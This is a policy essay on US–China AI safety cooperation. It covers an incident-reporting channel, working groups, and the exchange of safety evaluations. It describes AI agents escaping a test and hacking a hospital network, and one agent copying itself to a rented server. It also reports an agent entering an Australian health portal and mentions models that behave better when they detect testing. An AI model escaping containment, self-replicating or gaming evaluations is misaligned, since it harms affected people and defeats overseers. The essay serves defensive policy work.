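In 2026 Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial dialogue on AI, sounded out the Chinese side on American proposals for the official talks, according to one of Reuters' sources. Such a go-between is useful because either government can try out an idea and deny it if the other side objects. Mundie also knows both the technology and the people. Reuters separately reported that Microsoft's relationship with Beijing was among the deepest of any foreign technology company in China. That may give him better access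 in China, but it will also make some people in Washington wary of him.

Under this arrangement, Chinese officials can't be sure whether a private citizen is passing on the president's position, the Treasury's, or his own. American agencies he hasn't consulted may later refuse to carry out what he has discussed. His messages therefore need an official's confirmation before anyone relies on them, and he should have no part in handling a live incident.

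Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, wrote that participants discussed AI guardrails at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in late August, a few weeks before the official dialogue. That timing is good because drafts can still change. Chinese participants in such a meeting will normally report back to their government, and the Americans should want them to.

### Three groups under one political lead

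Bessent and He could keep overall charge, and each could appoint a full-time deputy for AI who has no part in the trade negotiations. The deputies would run three groups, one for each threat, made up of people who already work on that threat.

| Group | American side | Chinese side | Work in the first year | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | The national computer emergency response centre and the industry ministry | Criminal attacks on hospitals and banks; urgent notice of fixes that manufacturers have already released | State espionage and unfixed flaws |
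| Fraud | The FBI | The Ministry of Public Security | Trying out a common form for recording what AI did | Arrests and evidence, which stay in police channels; political speech |
| Loss of control | The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The internet regulator and technical institutes | The closed cases, and a list of serious events | Chip controls, model parameters and ways of escaping a test |

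Company engineers would attend the third group only while it discussed their own case. Military AI would stay with the defence ministries, as Godek and Elmgren suggest. An unofficial group could prepare comparisons of terms for all three groups, and the deputies would decide what to use.

Some cases will belong to more than one group. In the power company example, the cyberattack group would start, because at first nobody knows who or what the intruder is. If the records showed that an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the third group would receive a copy and study the failure while the cyberattack group kept dealing with the damage. The deputies would settle any dispute over who does what. Without such a rule, each group might wait for another to act.

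The talks would take a modest amount of staff time. Suppose each of the three groups meets four times a year, and each side sends eight people who spend five working days on preparation, travel and the meeting. That takes 480 working days a year on each side. Two meetings a year between the political leads, with ten people a side, add 100 days, and a permanent office of three adds about 660. The total of about 1,240 days is the work of fewer than six full-time officials on each side. These numbers are assumptions, but even twice the total would be less staff time than many trade negotiations take.

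The talks would take up the time of the few people in either government who understand how an AI agent escapes from a test, and who have to respond when one does. Lawyers and intelligence agencies also have to approve every disclosure, which could take longer than the meetings. Separate groups on cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control would each need their own approvals, so a single group would be quicker to start. But it would put police officers in the same meetings as people who want to discuss how to contain AI agents during tests, and one dispute about hacking could use up the whole day.

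Under a single political lead, a missed trade meeting could also stop the groups' work. Separate groups wouldn't protect the work on fraud if the presidents fell out badly. When Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, it suspended cooperation on cross-border crime and legal assistance in criminal cases on the same day. Separate groups might protect the work from a smaller quarrel, provided Bessent and He agreed beforehand that the deputies and their groups would keep meeting when the two of them didn't. Beijing could break that promise as easily as it cancelled the maritime meetings, but it would have to decide to do so, because a missed trade meeting would no longer stop the groups automatically.

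## Setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel between their governments for dealing with AI incidents. It could help in an emergency, such as when an AI agent is inside a hospital's network, because groups that meet four times a year can't respond in time. The channel first needs staff and rules, and the governments have published almost no other details about it.

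In November, Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, EconoTimes reported. The warning would therefore come from the country whose company built the model. The last column of the table below is a suggestion.

| Decision | Public position | A workable first rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | No definition | Danger to life or essential services, or an intrusion by an AI system that could look like a state attack |
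| Who decides | Not stated | The sender decides whether to warn, and the other side may always ask |
| Which office answers | Not stated | A civilian office with staff on duty day and night |
| When the first message is due | Promptly, with no deadline | Two hours after the government learns of the incident |
| What it contains | Not stated | Facts the other side can use or check |
| How staff authenticate and translate it | Not stated | Signed text in both languages, on a fixed form |
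| What follows | Not stated | A receipt within 15 minutes, updates at fixed times and a review after 30 days |

### What counts, and who decides

In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an AI incident. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh give the most detailed answer in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They would count a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, endangering life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. A model that slowly becomes less reliable would not qualify.

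All three of Wu's examples could meet this definition if they were serious enough. But an agent that quietly entered a Chinese ministry's network and copied a few files would not, because nobody would be in danger. Beijing might still take it for American espionage or the start of an attack. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that the alerts American negotiators proposed in September could also cover an autonomous system doing something that looks like an attack. The channel needs both triggers, but near misses that stay inside one country can wait for the regular meetings.

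The governments also have to agree on who applies the definition. Wang Zhiyuan, a commentator on the Chinese business site Huxiu, thinks the main dispute is over who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security. He writes that China insists on reciprocity so that neither side can set the threshold alone.

A joint committee would be too slow. It's simpler to let each government decide when to send a warning, and to let the other ask questions at any time. The answer could be yes, no, "we don't know yet" or "we can't say". Elmgren and Koh also want a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments. This should suit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A government could keep an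 embarrassing incident to itself, but it could also do that under a binding rule if the other side couldn't find out.

### Which office answers

Asia Society lists nine American agencies or offices that could contribute, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly responsible for working with another country to reduce AI risks. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side of the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The State Department already operates a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and CAISI has contacts at the AI laboratories. In China, they would pair the foreign ministry with the internet regulator. Alternatively, the regulator could lead, which would put the technical experts in direct contact with the Americans.

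This arrangement leaves out the departments that run the dialogue. Bessent and He Lifeng would need to hear about a serious incident quickly, but a duty officer shouldn't have to wait for them before sending a warning. The duty officers should have authority to discuss only AI incidents. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or failed because of unrelated disputes.

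Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University would rather have a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated cyber operations could escalate before people intervene. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* explains that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. American policy makes that decision especially dangerous. In the Union of Concerned Scientists article *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests a possible nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

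Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to interrupt military contacts first. The governments could use both civilian and military channels, with the defence ministries handling incidents on military networks and the civilian office handling all others. An AI agent might enter both kinds of network, so both channels should use the same case number for a shared incident and send the same facts.

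### Earlier lines that nobody answered

The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their leaders in 1998. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on it went unanswered after the 1999 Belgrade bombing and the 2001 EP-3 collision. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's Asia coordinator, said in 2021 that the few times the Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

The two defence ministries have had their own telephone link since 2008, but a caller has to give 48 hours' notice. On 4 February 2023, just after shooting down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, although the equipment presumably worked and the link had never been formally suspended. The Chinese defence ministry later said the American action had not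 created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

Chinese officials may have needed the leadership to settle its position before they could say anything. They have also long suspected that crisis lines encourage American forces to take greater risks near China. New equipment wouldn't remove either obstacle. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing saw the September agreements on crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy alone could, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The history of the older lines suggests they depend on the political relationship at least as much as they support it.

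There are also better precedents. In September 2024 China notified the United States before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Washington and Moscow exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the New START nuclear treaty, mostly through their risk reduction centres. These centres date from a 1987 agreement and send written messages around the clock.

A written message can be useful even if no senior official wants to talk. If a Chinese duty officer reads that a certain hospital should disconnect a server, the officer can pass the warning on without deciding China's position on the incident. The AI channel should use text, and the duty officer should be able to confirm receipt without asking for permission. A daily test would show that the channel is staffed. The warning would still arrive even if Beijing ordered its staff not to reply.

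### What companies have to tell their governments

The nuclear comparison has a serious weakness, because a government knows about its own missile launches but may not know about incidents at the private companies that develop frontier AI. Al-Sayed points out that some recent AI break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. If a company doesn't notice that its agents have escaped, or doesn't report it, the duty officer in Washington won't know there is anything to pass on.

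| Rule | Who must report | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report an appropriate authority such as the police |
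| China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | Operators of networks in China | A "relatively major" incident, for example a leak of over a million people's data or direct losses above 5 million yuan | One hour for critical infrastructure, two for central government bodies, four for most others | The responsible department, the police or the internet regulator |
| The US federal law of 2022 on critical infrastructure | Operators of critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours after the operator reasonably believes it has happened, once the detailed rule takes effect | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |

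The Chinese deadlines are much shorter, but they apply to a different kind of report. A hospital in China must report an intrusion into its own network, but a Chinese AI company isn't clearly required to report that its agent has broken into a hospital in Ohio. SB 53 applies to developers, but its reporting threshold is high, and California may, but need not, forward reports to the federal government. Federal oversight of models remains largely voluntary.

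Each government will therefore usually learn about damage at home before it learns what its own companies have done abroad. As a result, the governments may use the channel more to ask questions than to give warnings. The affected government will ask whether an intruder belongs to a laboratory in the other country, and the other government will have to contact its laboratories to find out.

An incident in Australia shows how long reporting can take. An OpenAI agent reportedly entered a portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, but it doesn't say when, so these dates should be treated with some caution.

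If the dates are right, at least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew anything. Only better monitoring by the company, not a reporting deadline, would have shortened that part of the delay. Between 10 and 40 more days then passed before it told the government. A 15-day limit like the one in SB 53 might have helped here. But SB 53 itself may not have applied, since no injury is known, and it requires a report to California rather than to the country affected. Australia is a close American ally, and Beijing would find it harder to accept that Washington had known nothing for 84 days.

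Washington could improve reporting without a new law. CAISI already has testing agreements with leading laboratories and could ask them to add a promise to report, within 24 hours, any agent that enters a foreign system without permission. China's internet regulator could require the same of Chinese companies. Companies can report only what they detect, so both governments should also ask how laboratories monitor their agents.

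### Writing and sending the first message

The two-hour reporting limit should start when a government learns of the incident, because it can't report one it doesn't know about. Requiring 48 hours' notice for a call between the two defence ministries would be too slow, since GPT-6.2 Astra could typically finish Britain's Zero Energy test three times in that period.

In a first message, the sender has to state what happened, where and when, whether it is still going on, and what the recipient should do. The sender should also say what they don't know and when they will send the next update. Elmgren and Koh suggest basing the reporting form on existing ones, such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, which would save the negotiators some work.

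The staff also need to know that a message is genuine. Someone who wanted a Chinese power company to disconnect its control system could send a false American warning. A digital signature is better proof of the sender than a telephone call, because attackers can clone voices. The sender's computer uses a secret key to produce a code for each message, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key that officials have exchanged in person. A valid signature shows that the message came from someone with the secret key and that nobody altered it on the way, but the message could still be false, and a thief could have stolen the key. For urgent messages, the recipient should also call back on a number agreed beforehand. The equipment should run separately from ordinary office networks, which an attacker may already have entered.

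Translating even a single word can cause trouble. The Chinese name of the channel uses shijian (事件), which means an event or incident. Another common word, shigu (事故), means an accident, so a translator who chose it in the first hour would be calling the event unintentional before anyone knew whether it was. Most of a first message can consist of tick boxes, numbers and agreed terms. The sender should write the rest in its own language and attach a translation, and both governments should treat the original as authoritative. Each time should appear in both time zones, because Monday evening in Washington is already Tuesday morning in Beijing.

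### Agents in a hospital network

Suppose an American laboratory is testing its agents' hacking skills one afternoon. Some of the agents escape the test environment and enter the network of a large hospital in Chengdu, where it is the middle of the night.

| Hours after entry | Beijing time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tuesday 02:00 | The agents enter the hospital's network. |
| 3 | 05:00 | Staff find that the appointment system has frozen, and start using paper records for emergency patients. |
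| 4 | 06:00 | The hospital reports an intrusion. Investigators see traffic from American servers, and Beijing asks Washington whether it knows the source. |
| 4½ | 06:30 | Washington answers that it doesn't know yet and is asking the laboratories. |
| 5½ | 07:30 | An engineer at the laboratory notices connections that the test shouldn't have allowed, and stops it. |
| 6 | 08:00 | The laboratory calls CAISI. |
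| 7 | 09:00 | Washington sends its first warning. Beijing confirms receipt within 15 minutes. |
| 9 | 11:00 | The hospital still sees activity. The laboratory finds that one agent had copied itself to a rented server in Singapore, and Washington tells Beijing. |
| 11 | 13:00 | The hosting company shuts down the server, and the activity ends. |
| 24 | Wednesday 02:00 | Washington sends a list of the files the agents opened. The two sides set a date for a review. |

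The answer at 06:30 matters a good deal. An American official might be tempted to deny everything, since the US government hadn't ordered an attack. Two and a half hours later, the US government would have to admit that the agents were American, and Chinese officials would remember the denial.

The first warning could read as follows:

> **Urgent: case 1, message 1, Monday 20:00 Washington / Tuesday 09:00 Beijing.** AI agents belonging to [company] entered the network of [hospital] in Chengdu at about 02:00 Beijing time on Tuesday. The company was testing the agents and had not authorised them to leave the test environment. We have found no US government order for this activity and are still checking. The company stopped the test at 07:30 Beijing time, but we have not confirmed that every agent has stopped. The agents used the addresses in the attached list and may have copied staff passwords.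 We do not know whether they changed patient records or prescriptions, so please check both before relying on them. Please also disconnect the two servers named in the list, preserve your logs and tell us whether you have seen activity since 07:30. We will write again by 11:00 Beijing time, even if we have nothing new. This is a safety warning and does not determine legal responsibility.

Washington should withhold how the agents escaped, the model's parameters, the full instructions for the test and anything American intelligence knows about Chinese networks. If the agents used a flaw in the hospital's software, Washington could tell the manufacturer, then share the details with Beijing once a fix is available.

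OpenAI has called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure worldwide to set up secure channels for such warnings, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit* (2026). A direct call from the laboratory might have reached the hospital an hour earlier than a message through the Chinese authorities, but the message would be easier to believe. A night-shift technician in Chengdu would have good reason to suspect fraud if a stranger from an American company called and asked them to disconnect two servers.

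### Showing that nobody intended an attack

The researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November, called the proposed hotline "a step in the right direction". But he pointed out that if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. In Chengdu, Washington can't fully assure Beijing of this, because a government that had ordered the intrusion could send the same warning.

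Washington can make Beijing more likely to believe that the incident was an accident by giving facts that the hospital can check. If the addresses and times match the hospital's logs, Beijing knows that the Americans have found the right agents. Washington can also add something the hospital hadn't noticed, such as the copied passwords, which an attacker would rather keep secret. Naming the company also makes the warning more credible, because it does the American side some harm.

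The activity after 07:30 would make Beijing doubt the account, so Washington admits in its first message that some agents may still be running. If Washington had claimed at 09:00 that everything was over, the copy in Singapore would have looked like proof that it had lied. Beijing would also be suspicious if the agents had ignored the appointment system and searched for the medical records of army officers, or if this was the third such accident in a year.

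The laboratory's own records are the best evidence of what it asked the agents to do, but Washington won't want to hand them over on the first day. The laboratory can instead send a cryptographic hash of each part of the records, which is a short code calculated from that part's contents. Any change to the contents would produce a different code. If the laboratory later shows Chinese engineers one part, they can use its hash to confirm that nobody has edited it since Tuesday morning. The hashes can't show that the records were complete or accurate when the laboratory made them. An independent investigation like METR's after the Hugging Face attack would help too, though Beijing may not consider an American organisation independent.

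### False alarms and misuse

A false warning can do harm, for example by leading a hospital to disconnect its systems and postpone surgeries. AI can also produce false warnings. Wang recounts a CNN report about American special operations analysts who used a chatbot during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it wasn't aware of the matter. Wang suggests that this case led to the incident channel, but his evidence is mainly that talks took place two days after CNN published the story.

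A second person should check each warning against the original data and mark each claim as confirmed or suspected. The form should make warnings easy to withdraw. But checking takes time that a hospital may not have, and after a few withdrawals the recipient will take the next warning less seriously.

A company that admits its agents entered a hospital's systems may face claims from patients, so its lawyers will want to delay reporting it. The two governments could agree that a warning is not an admission of responsibility and that neither will use it as evidence in court. Patients could still establish the facts in the warning from the hospital's logs. The agreement also wouldn't prevent a political dispute. In 2001 the American ambassador wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the death of the Chinese pilot. China published this as something close to an apology, while Washington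 denied that it had apologised. Al-Sayed has the opposite concern, that messages between governments will draw attention away from the developers who are responsible. The agreement should leave patients free to sue and regulators free to investigate.

Both sides will also use the channel to learn about each other. If Beijing asks about an intrusion within an hour of its start, Washington learns how quickly the Chinese detected it. A series of questions about different hospitals could reveal which ones are well monitored. A fixed form limits what each side gives away, and the duty officers can refuse questions that go beyond it. Neither side can hide everything, because the other can learn even from the time of a message.

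A government might also attack on purpose and then call it an accident. To discourage this, the agreement should state that a warning doesn't limit the other side's right to respond, and that the sender is expected to stop the activity, answer questions and take part in the review after 30 days. A state with a carefully prepared false account could still pass these checks once. A repeated pattern would be easier to recognise, so both offices should keep a list of every warning and how each case ended.

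## Exchanging safety tests without giving away secrets

Testing a model before its release may reveal a problem earlier than a message on the incident channel, which comes after an agent has already escaped. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange good practice on this testing. Cai would also support an exchange, including on red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), common test formats and ways of tracing where content came from. But China wouldn't treat one country's results as a standard its companies must meet, and Cai rules out intrusive audits of a model's weights (its trained parameters), training data or core engineering parameters.

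Bessent's aim fits within those limits, because a government can explain how it tests a model without showing the model. Trump, who believes American AI is at least a year ahead, set his own limit in September when he told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks this confidence makes it easier for Trump to approve talks, but he told AFP, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that a grand bargain on AI was very unlikely.

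### What a safety evaluation consists of

A safety evaluation starts from a risk, such as a model breaking into a company's network without human help. The testers turn the risk into tasks, such as copying a particular file from a simulated network. They give the model tools, perhaps a command line and a browser. Supporting software, often called a harness, passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the output and helps the model keep track of a long job. The testers then score what the model did and usually report the share of tasks or attempts that succeeded.

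Scoring is harder for agents than for chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether it booked the right flight. An agent that paid with another customer's card would pass, and testers would notice the theft only if they read every step. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world.

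### From shared terms to model weights

The parts of an evaluation differ a good deal in what they give away.

| What one side hands over | What the other side gains | Suitable for the first year? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | The categories the first side uses, mostly public already | Yes |
| Methods | A way to run the test, and sometimes a way to get more out of a model | Yes, except techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities |
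| Summary results | A rough idea of what a model can do | Yes, for released models |
| Test items | Knowledge of what the testers know and fear, and a target to train on | Only items written for publication |
| Model access | Use of the model | Only if the public already has access |
| Model weights | A copy it can run and alter without supervision | Only for open-weight models |

The order is approximate, because a method can be more sensitive than a result if it includes a trick for improving the model's performance. Telling language models to "think step by step" once greatly improved their answers on many tasks, and some companies later built that instruction into their products. A government that shared an equally effective trick for hacking tasks would help the other side's hackers.

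Sharing test items carries a different risk, because they can help someone build the dangerous ability being tested. A set of hard questions about making a pathogen, with the answers, teaches part of how to make one. Even without answers, a good test shows anyone trying to build the ability whether they are making progress.

### Which joint research is safer

Both warnings come from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), who reviewed past cooperation on strategic technologies and current US–China work on AI and identified four risks of joint research. Such research could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets about other technologies, or give a participant the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. The researchers then judged four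 areas of research against these risks.

Verification and protocols were judged less difficult. Verification covers ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Work on protocols mostly involves writing down what both sides already know.

The other two areas, shared infrastructure and evaluations, seemed harder. Computers bought for safety research can also train dangerous models. A joint hacking test may require knowledge that matters to national security or privileged access to a model. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise rivals to avoid these areas, but suggest starting with safer work, such as tests for false or biased answers and the general software that runs tests.

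Bessent's proposal falls between the two groups. Testing a model together is one of the harder activities, but agreeing on how to write up a test is work on protocols. The problem with such work is that countries and companies often use standards to favour themselves. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department's testing centre received a mandate that includes helping "to ensure US dominance of international AI standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. Chinese negotiators can cite that mandate as a reason to distrust any draft the Americans offer.

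The study bases its rankings on argument, not on experiments or a survey of officials, and doesn't compare how useful each area would be. None of its many authors listed an affiliation with a Chinese institution. A Chinese team might have considered verification riskier, because research into checking claims about data centres could lead to demands to inspect them.

### Mythos, Fable and the limits of access

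Testers with access to a model learn far more than a summary would tell them, because they can choose their own tasks and follow up on anything odd. But they can also use the model for other purposes, and serious testing often requires a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that developers frequently give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. If Washington gave a Chinese state laboratory Claude Mythos in that form, the laboratory could use it for hacking.

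Anthropic had already left Chinese institutions out of its first round of access to Mythos. The Commerce Department's order in June went further, barring foreign users in general from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. On its face, the order covered allies as well as China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted it after nearly three weeks and said Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Even then, only approved American users could use Mythos 5.

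Test results seem to have had little effect on any of this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the department's testing centre apparently examined the model days before it went offline, but that the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among people close to Trump, including Bessent. A Chinese laboratory therefore couldn't expect to earn access by cooperating on tests. Bessent couldn't safely promise access either, since the next decision might go against him.

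Americans have much easier access to Chinese models, because they can download the open-weight ones without asking. The American centre has published assessments of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but NDTV notes that it has revealed little about how it evaluates models. If Washington cited such an assessment as a reason to keep a Chinese model out of other countries, it would be doing what Cai objects to. The Chinese company would also struggle to identify any mistakes in the testing.

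Engineers are working on a compromise in which the tester never sees the model's weights and the model's owner never sees the test questions. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early trials suggest that testers can at least keep their questions private. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the American centre began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 on evaluations that keep data confidential. However, whichever government hosts the computers could tamper with them. The method also does not address the main objection to giving a rival access if the rival can ask the model to write an attack and read the answer.

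### One model, two scores

If the two governments exchange only results, they will need a common testing procedure, because the software supporting a model can greatly change its score. For example, an American model might score 63 percent on a set of puzzles with the testers' standard software, and 100 percent on the same puzzles that same day with software its developer designed to help it keep track of a long task.

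If a Chinese laboratory announced a score of 80 percent that day for a model running on its own software, newspapers could use genuine scores to report either a Chinese lead of 17 points or an American lead of 20.

A model's score on a safety test can also depend on the software used with it. Using standard software gives a fairer comparison between two models. But a spy or a criminal will use the best software available, so the higher score may be a better guide to what they could do with the model. Governments that want both a fair comparison and an estimate of what misuse could achieve need to run the test both ways and label the results.

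### What to settle before comparing

The two governments would have to write down other choices besides the supporting software. Several settings have to differ between cyber and loss-of-control tests, because a cyber test measures what a model can do when someone wants it to attack, while a loss-of-control test measures what it does when nobody wants it to.

| Choice | Cyber test | Loss-of-control test |
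|---|---|---|
| Risk | The model breaks into a network without human help | The agent exceeds its limits or resists being stopped |
| Version of the model | Safeguards off, to measure ability | The version that customers will use, with its normal safeguards |
| Tasks | A simulated network with fixed flaws and defences | Ordinary work that the agent could finish sooner by breaking a rule |
| Instructions | A target and permission to attack it | Clear limits, and no hint that this is a test |
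| Tools and supporting software | Hacking tools, plus the same software for every model | Ordinary office tools, and a stop command that works |
| Effort | Maximum time, cost and number of attempts | Enough runs to catch rare behaviour |
| Scoring | Steps completed and goals reached | Every action in the log, marked by people who don't know whose model it is |
| Result | Successes out of all attempts | How often the agent broke a limit, and how seriously |

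The number of attempts can greatly affect how a test result is reported. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, on average, has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. One government could truthfully report that the model "solved the task", and the other that it fails nine times out of ten.

Tests can miss rare behaviour. If an agent ignores a stop command in 1 percent of runs, testers have a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures in 100 runs. They would need about 300 runs without a failure to say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below 1 percent. A report that an agent "never" resisted therefore means little unless it gives the number of runs.

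The two sides also have to agree on what counts as a failure. An agent might open a forbidden folder, then correct the mistake by closing it. American testers might ignore this, while Chinese testers might record it as a loss of control. Before either side tests anything new, the delegations could grade the same 20 logs separately and discuss any they graded differently.

### Parallel testing

With a written procedure, each government could run the same public test on its own country's models and send the other a short report. Bucknall and colleagues would call this "coordination", because the parties work separately towards a common goal. They use "collaboration" for joint exercises, such as the American and British institutes' testing of OpenAI's o1 model.

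Both sides should try the procedure first on two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, because each can download an identical copy. If Chinese testers reported that a model had completed 15 of 20 tasks and American testers reported 5, the gap would probably come from unclear instructions or one team's faulty software setup, since both had tested the same model. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured an underground nuclear explosion at each country's test site to compare their methods. Bucknall and colleagues cite this Joint Verification Experiment as an example of cooperation between rivals that helped arms control.

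The reports on closed models would then show that each country has people who can run the test, which models they claim to have tested before release, and roughly how those models did. The reports wouldn't explain how a company built its model or cover any model that a government chose not to disclose.

A government could mislead the other side without making up any results. It could test last year's version of a model or leave the safeguards on in a cyber test. It could use weak supporting software to make a dangerous model look harmless, or run the tests five times and report only the most convenient run. A company could also train its model on the public tasks so that it behaved well only on those. Even an honest government might send a false result, because some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better then.

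Fresh tasks would make it harder to prepare for the test. Each government could choose a secret number and send the other a cryptographic hash of it, the kind of code the American laboratory could use to protect its records in the Chengdu case. Once both hashes had arrived, the governments would reveal their numbers, and a public program would combine them to generate the tasks. Neither side could predict the tasks or change its number after seeing the other's. But this wouldn't stop either side from lying about how its model performed.

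Once a Chinese open-weight model was released, Americans could repeat a test on it and see whether the reported result was plausible. Chinese testers mostly couldn't do the same with the leading American models, because those are closed. Beijing would therefore have to take more of the reported results on trust, which doesn't fit well with the reciprocity Cai wants. Washington could partly make up for this by sharing complete logs from a few harmless tasks.

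Cai's refusal to treat results as a compliance standard helps, because both governments would have a strong reason to cheat if a bad score could keep a model off the market, and less reason if it only started a discussion between engineers. A good first subject would be whether an agent stops when told to, because the test requires no hacking secrets and both governments want agents to stop.

### Detecting deepfakes and tracing content

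Cai's list also includes deepfake detection. A detector can help forgers in a way that a test of the stop command can't, though detection seems an easier subject because both countries want to stop criminals who clone voices. A criminal with a copy of the detector can run a fake through it, make small changes and try again until the fake passes, without understanding how the software works.

The two governments could instead exchange fakes that criminals have already used, along with the error rates of their own detectors, so that each could improve its software. If each country's detectors were trained mainly on voices in its main language, Mandarin recordings would be especially useful to the FBI and American recordings to the Chinese police.

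The two sides should exchange both the share of fakes a detector misses and the share of genuine calls it wrongly flags, because a single accuracy figure can mislead. If one telephone call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, a million calls include 1,000 fakes. A detector that correctly classifies 99 percent of both real and cloned voices catches 990 of them but also flags 9,990 genuine calls, so only about 9 percent of its warnings are correct. A bank could use those warnings to decide which payments to check again, but they are too unreliable to show that a customer is a criminal.

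Provenance methods instead record where genuine or AI-made material comes from. Bucknall and colleagues place them under verification, one of their two less difficult areas. Under an open specification called C2PA, a camera or program attaches a digitally signed record to the file, and the record no longer matches if the file is later changed. Publishing the format doesn't let a forger sign as a trusted camera, because that takes the camera's secret key. But a forger can remove the record, so a missing record doesn't show whether the file is genuine. Watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the picture or sound itself, are harder to remove by accident, but if anyone can use the checker, forgers can practise against it as they would against a detector.

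China already requires hidden labels in the metadata of AI-made content. Engineers from both countries could make sure that American platforms can read those labels and that Chinese platforms can read C2PA records. They would exchange formats rather than secrets. The shared part of the record should name the tool but not the person who used it, because otherwise the exchange could help a government trace someone who made a video mocking it.

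### Who would run the tests

The American partner in exchanging safety tests would probably be CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn. In China, several bodies share the work.

| Body | What it does | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, US Commerce Department | Tests American models before release, and foreign ones | Voluntary agreements; it can't block a release |
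| Director of the US National Security Agency | Sets a classified standard for cyber abilities and decides which models meet it | An executive order, though companies take part voluntarily |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Reviews many public generative AI services before launch | Legal power over registration |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Tests models and organises industry commitments | Advisory; it belongs to the industry ministry |
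| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links Chinese institutes and represents them abroad | No known power over companies |

CAISSI has experience but little power. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and all five leading American laboratories had agreed to take part, but it had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, and it still wasn't publishing them in November.

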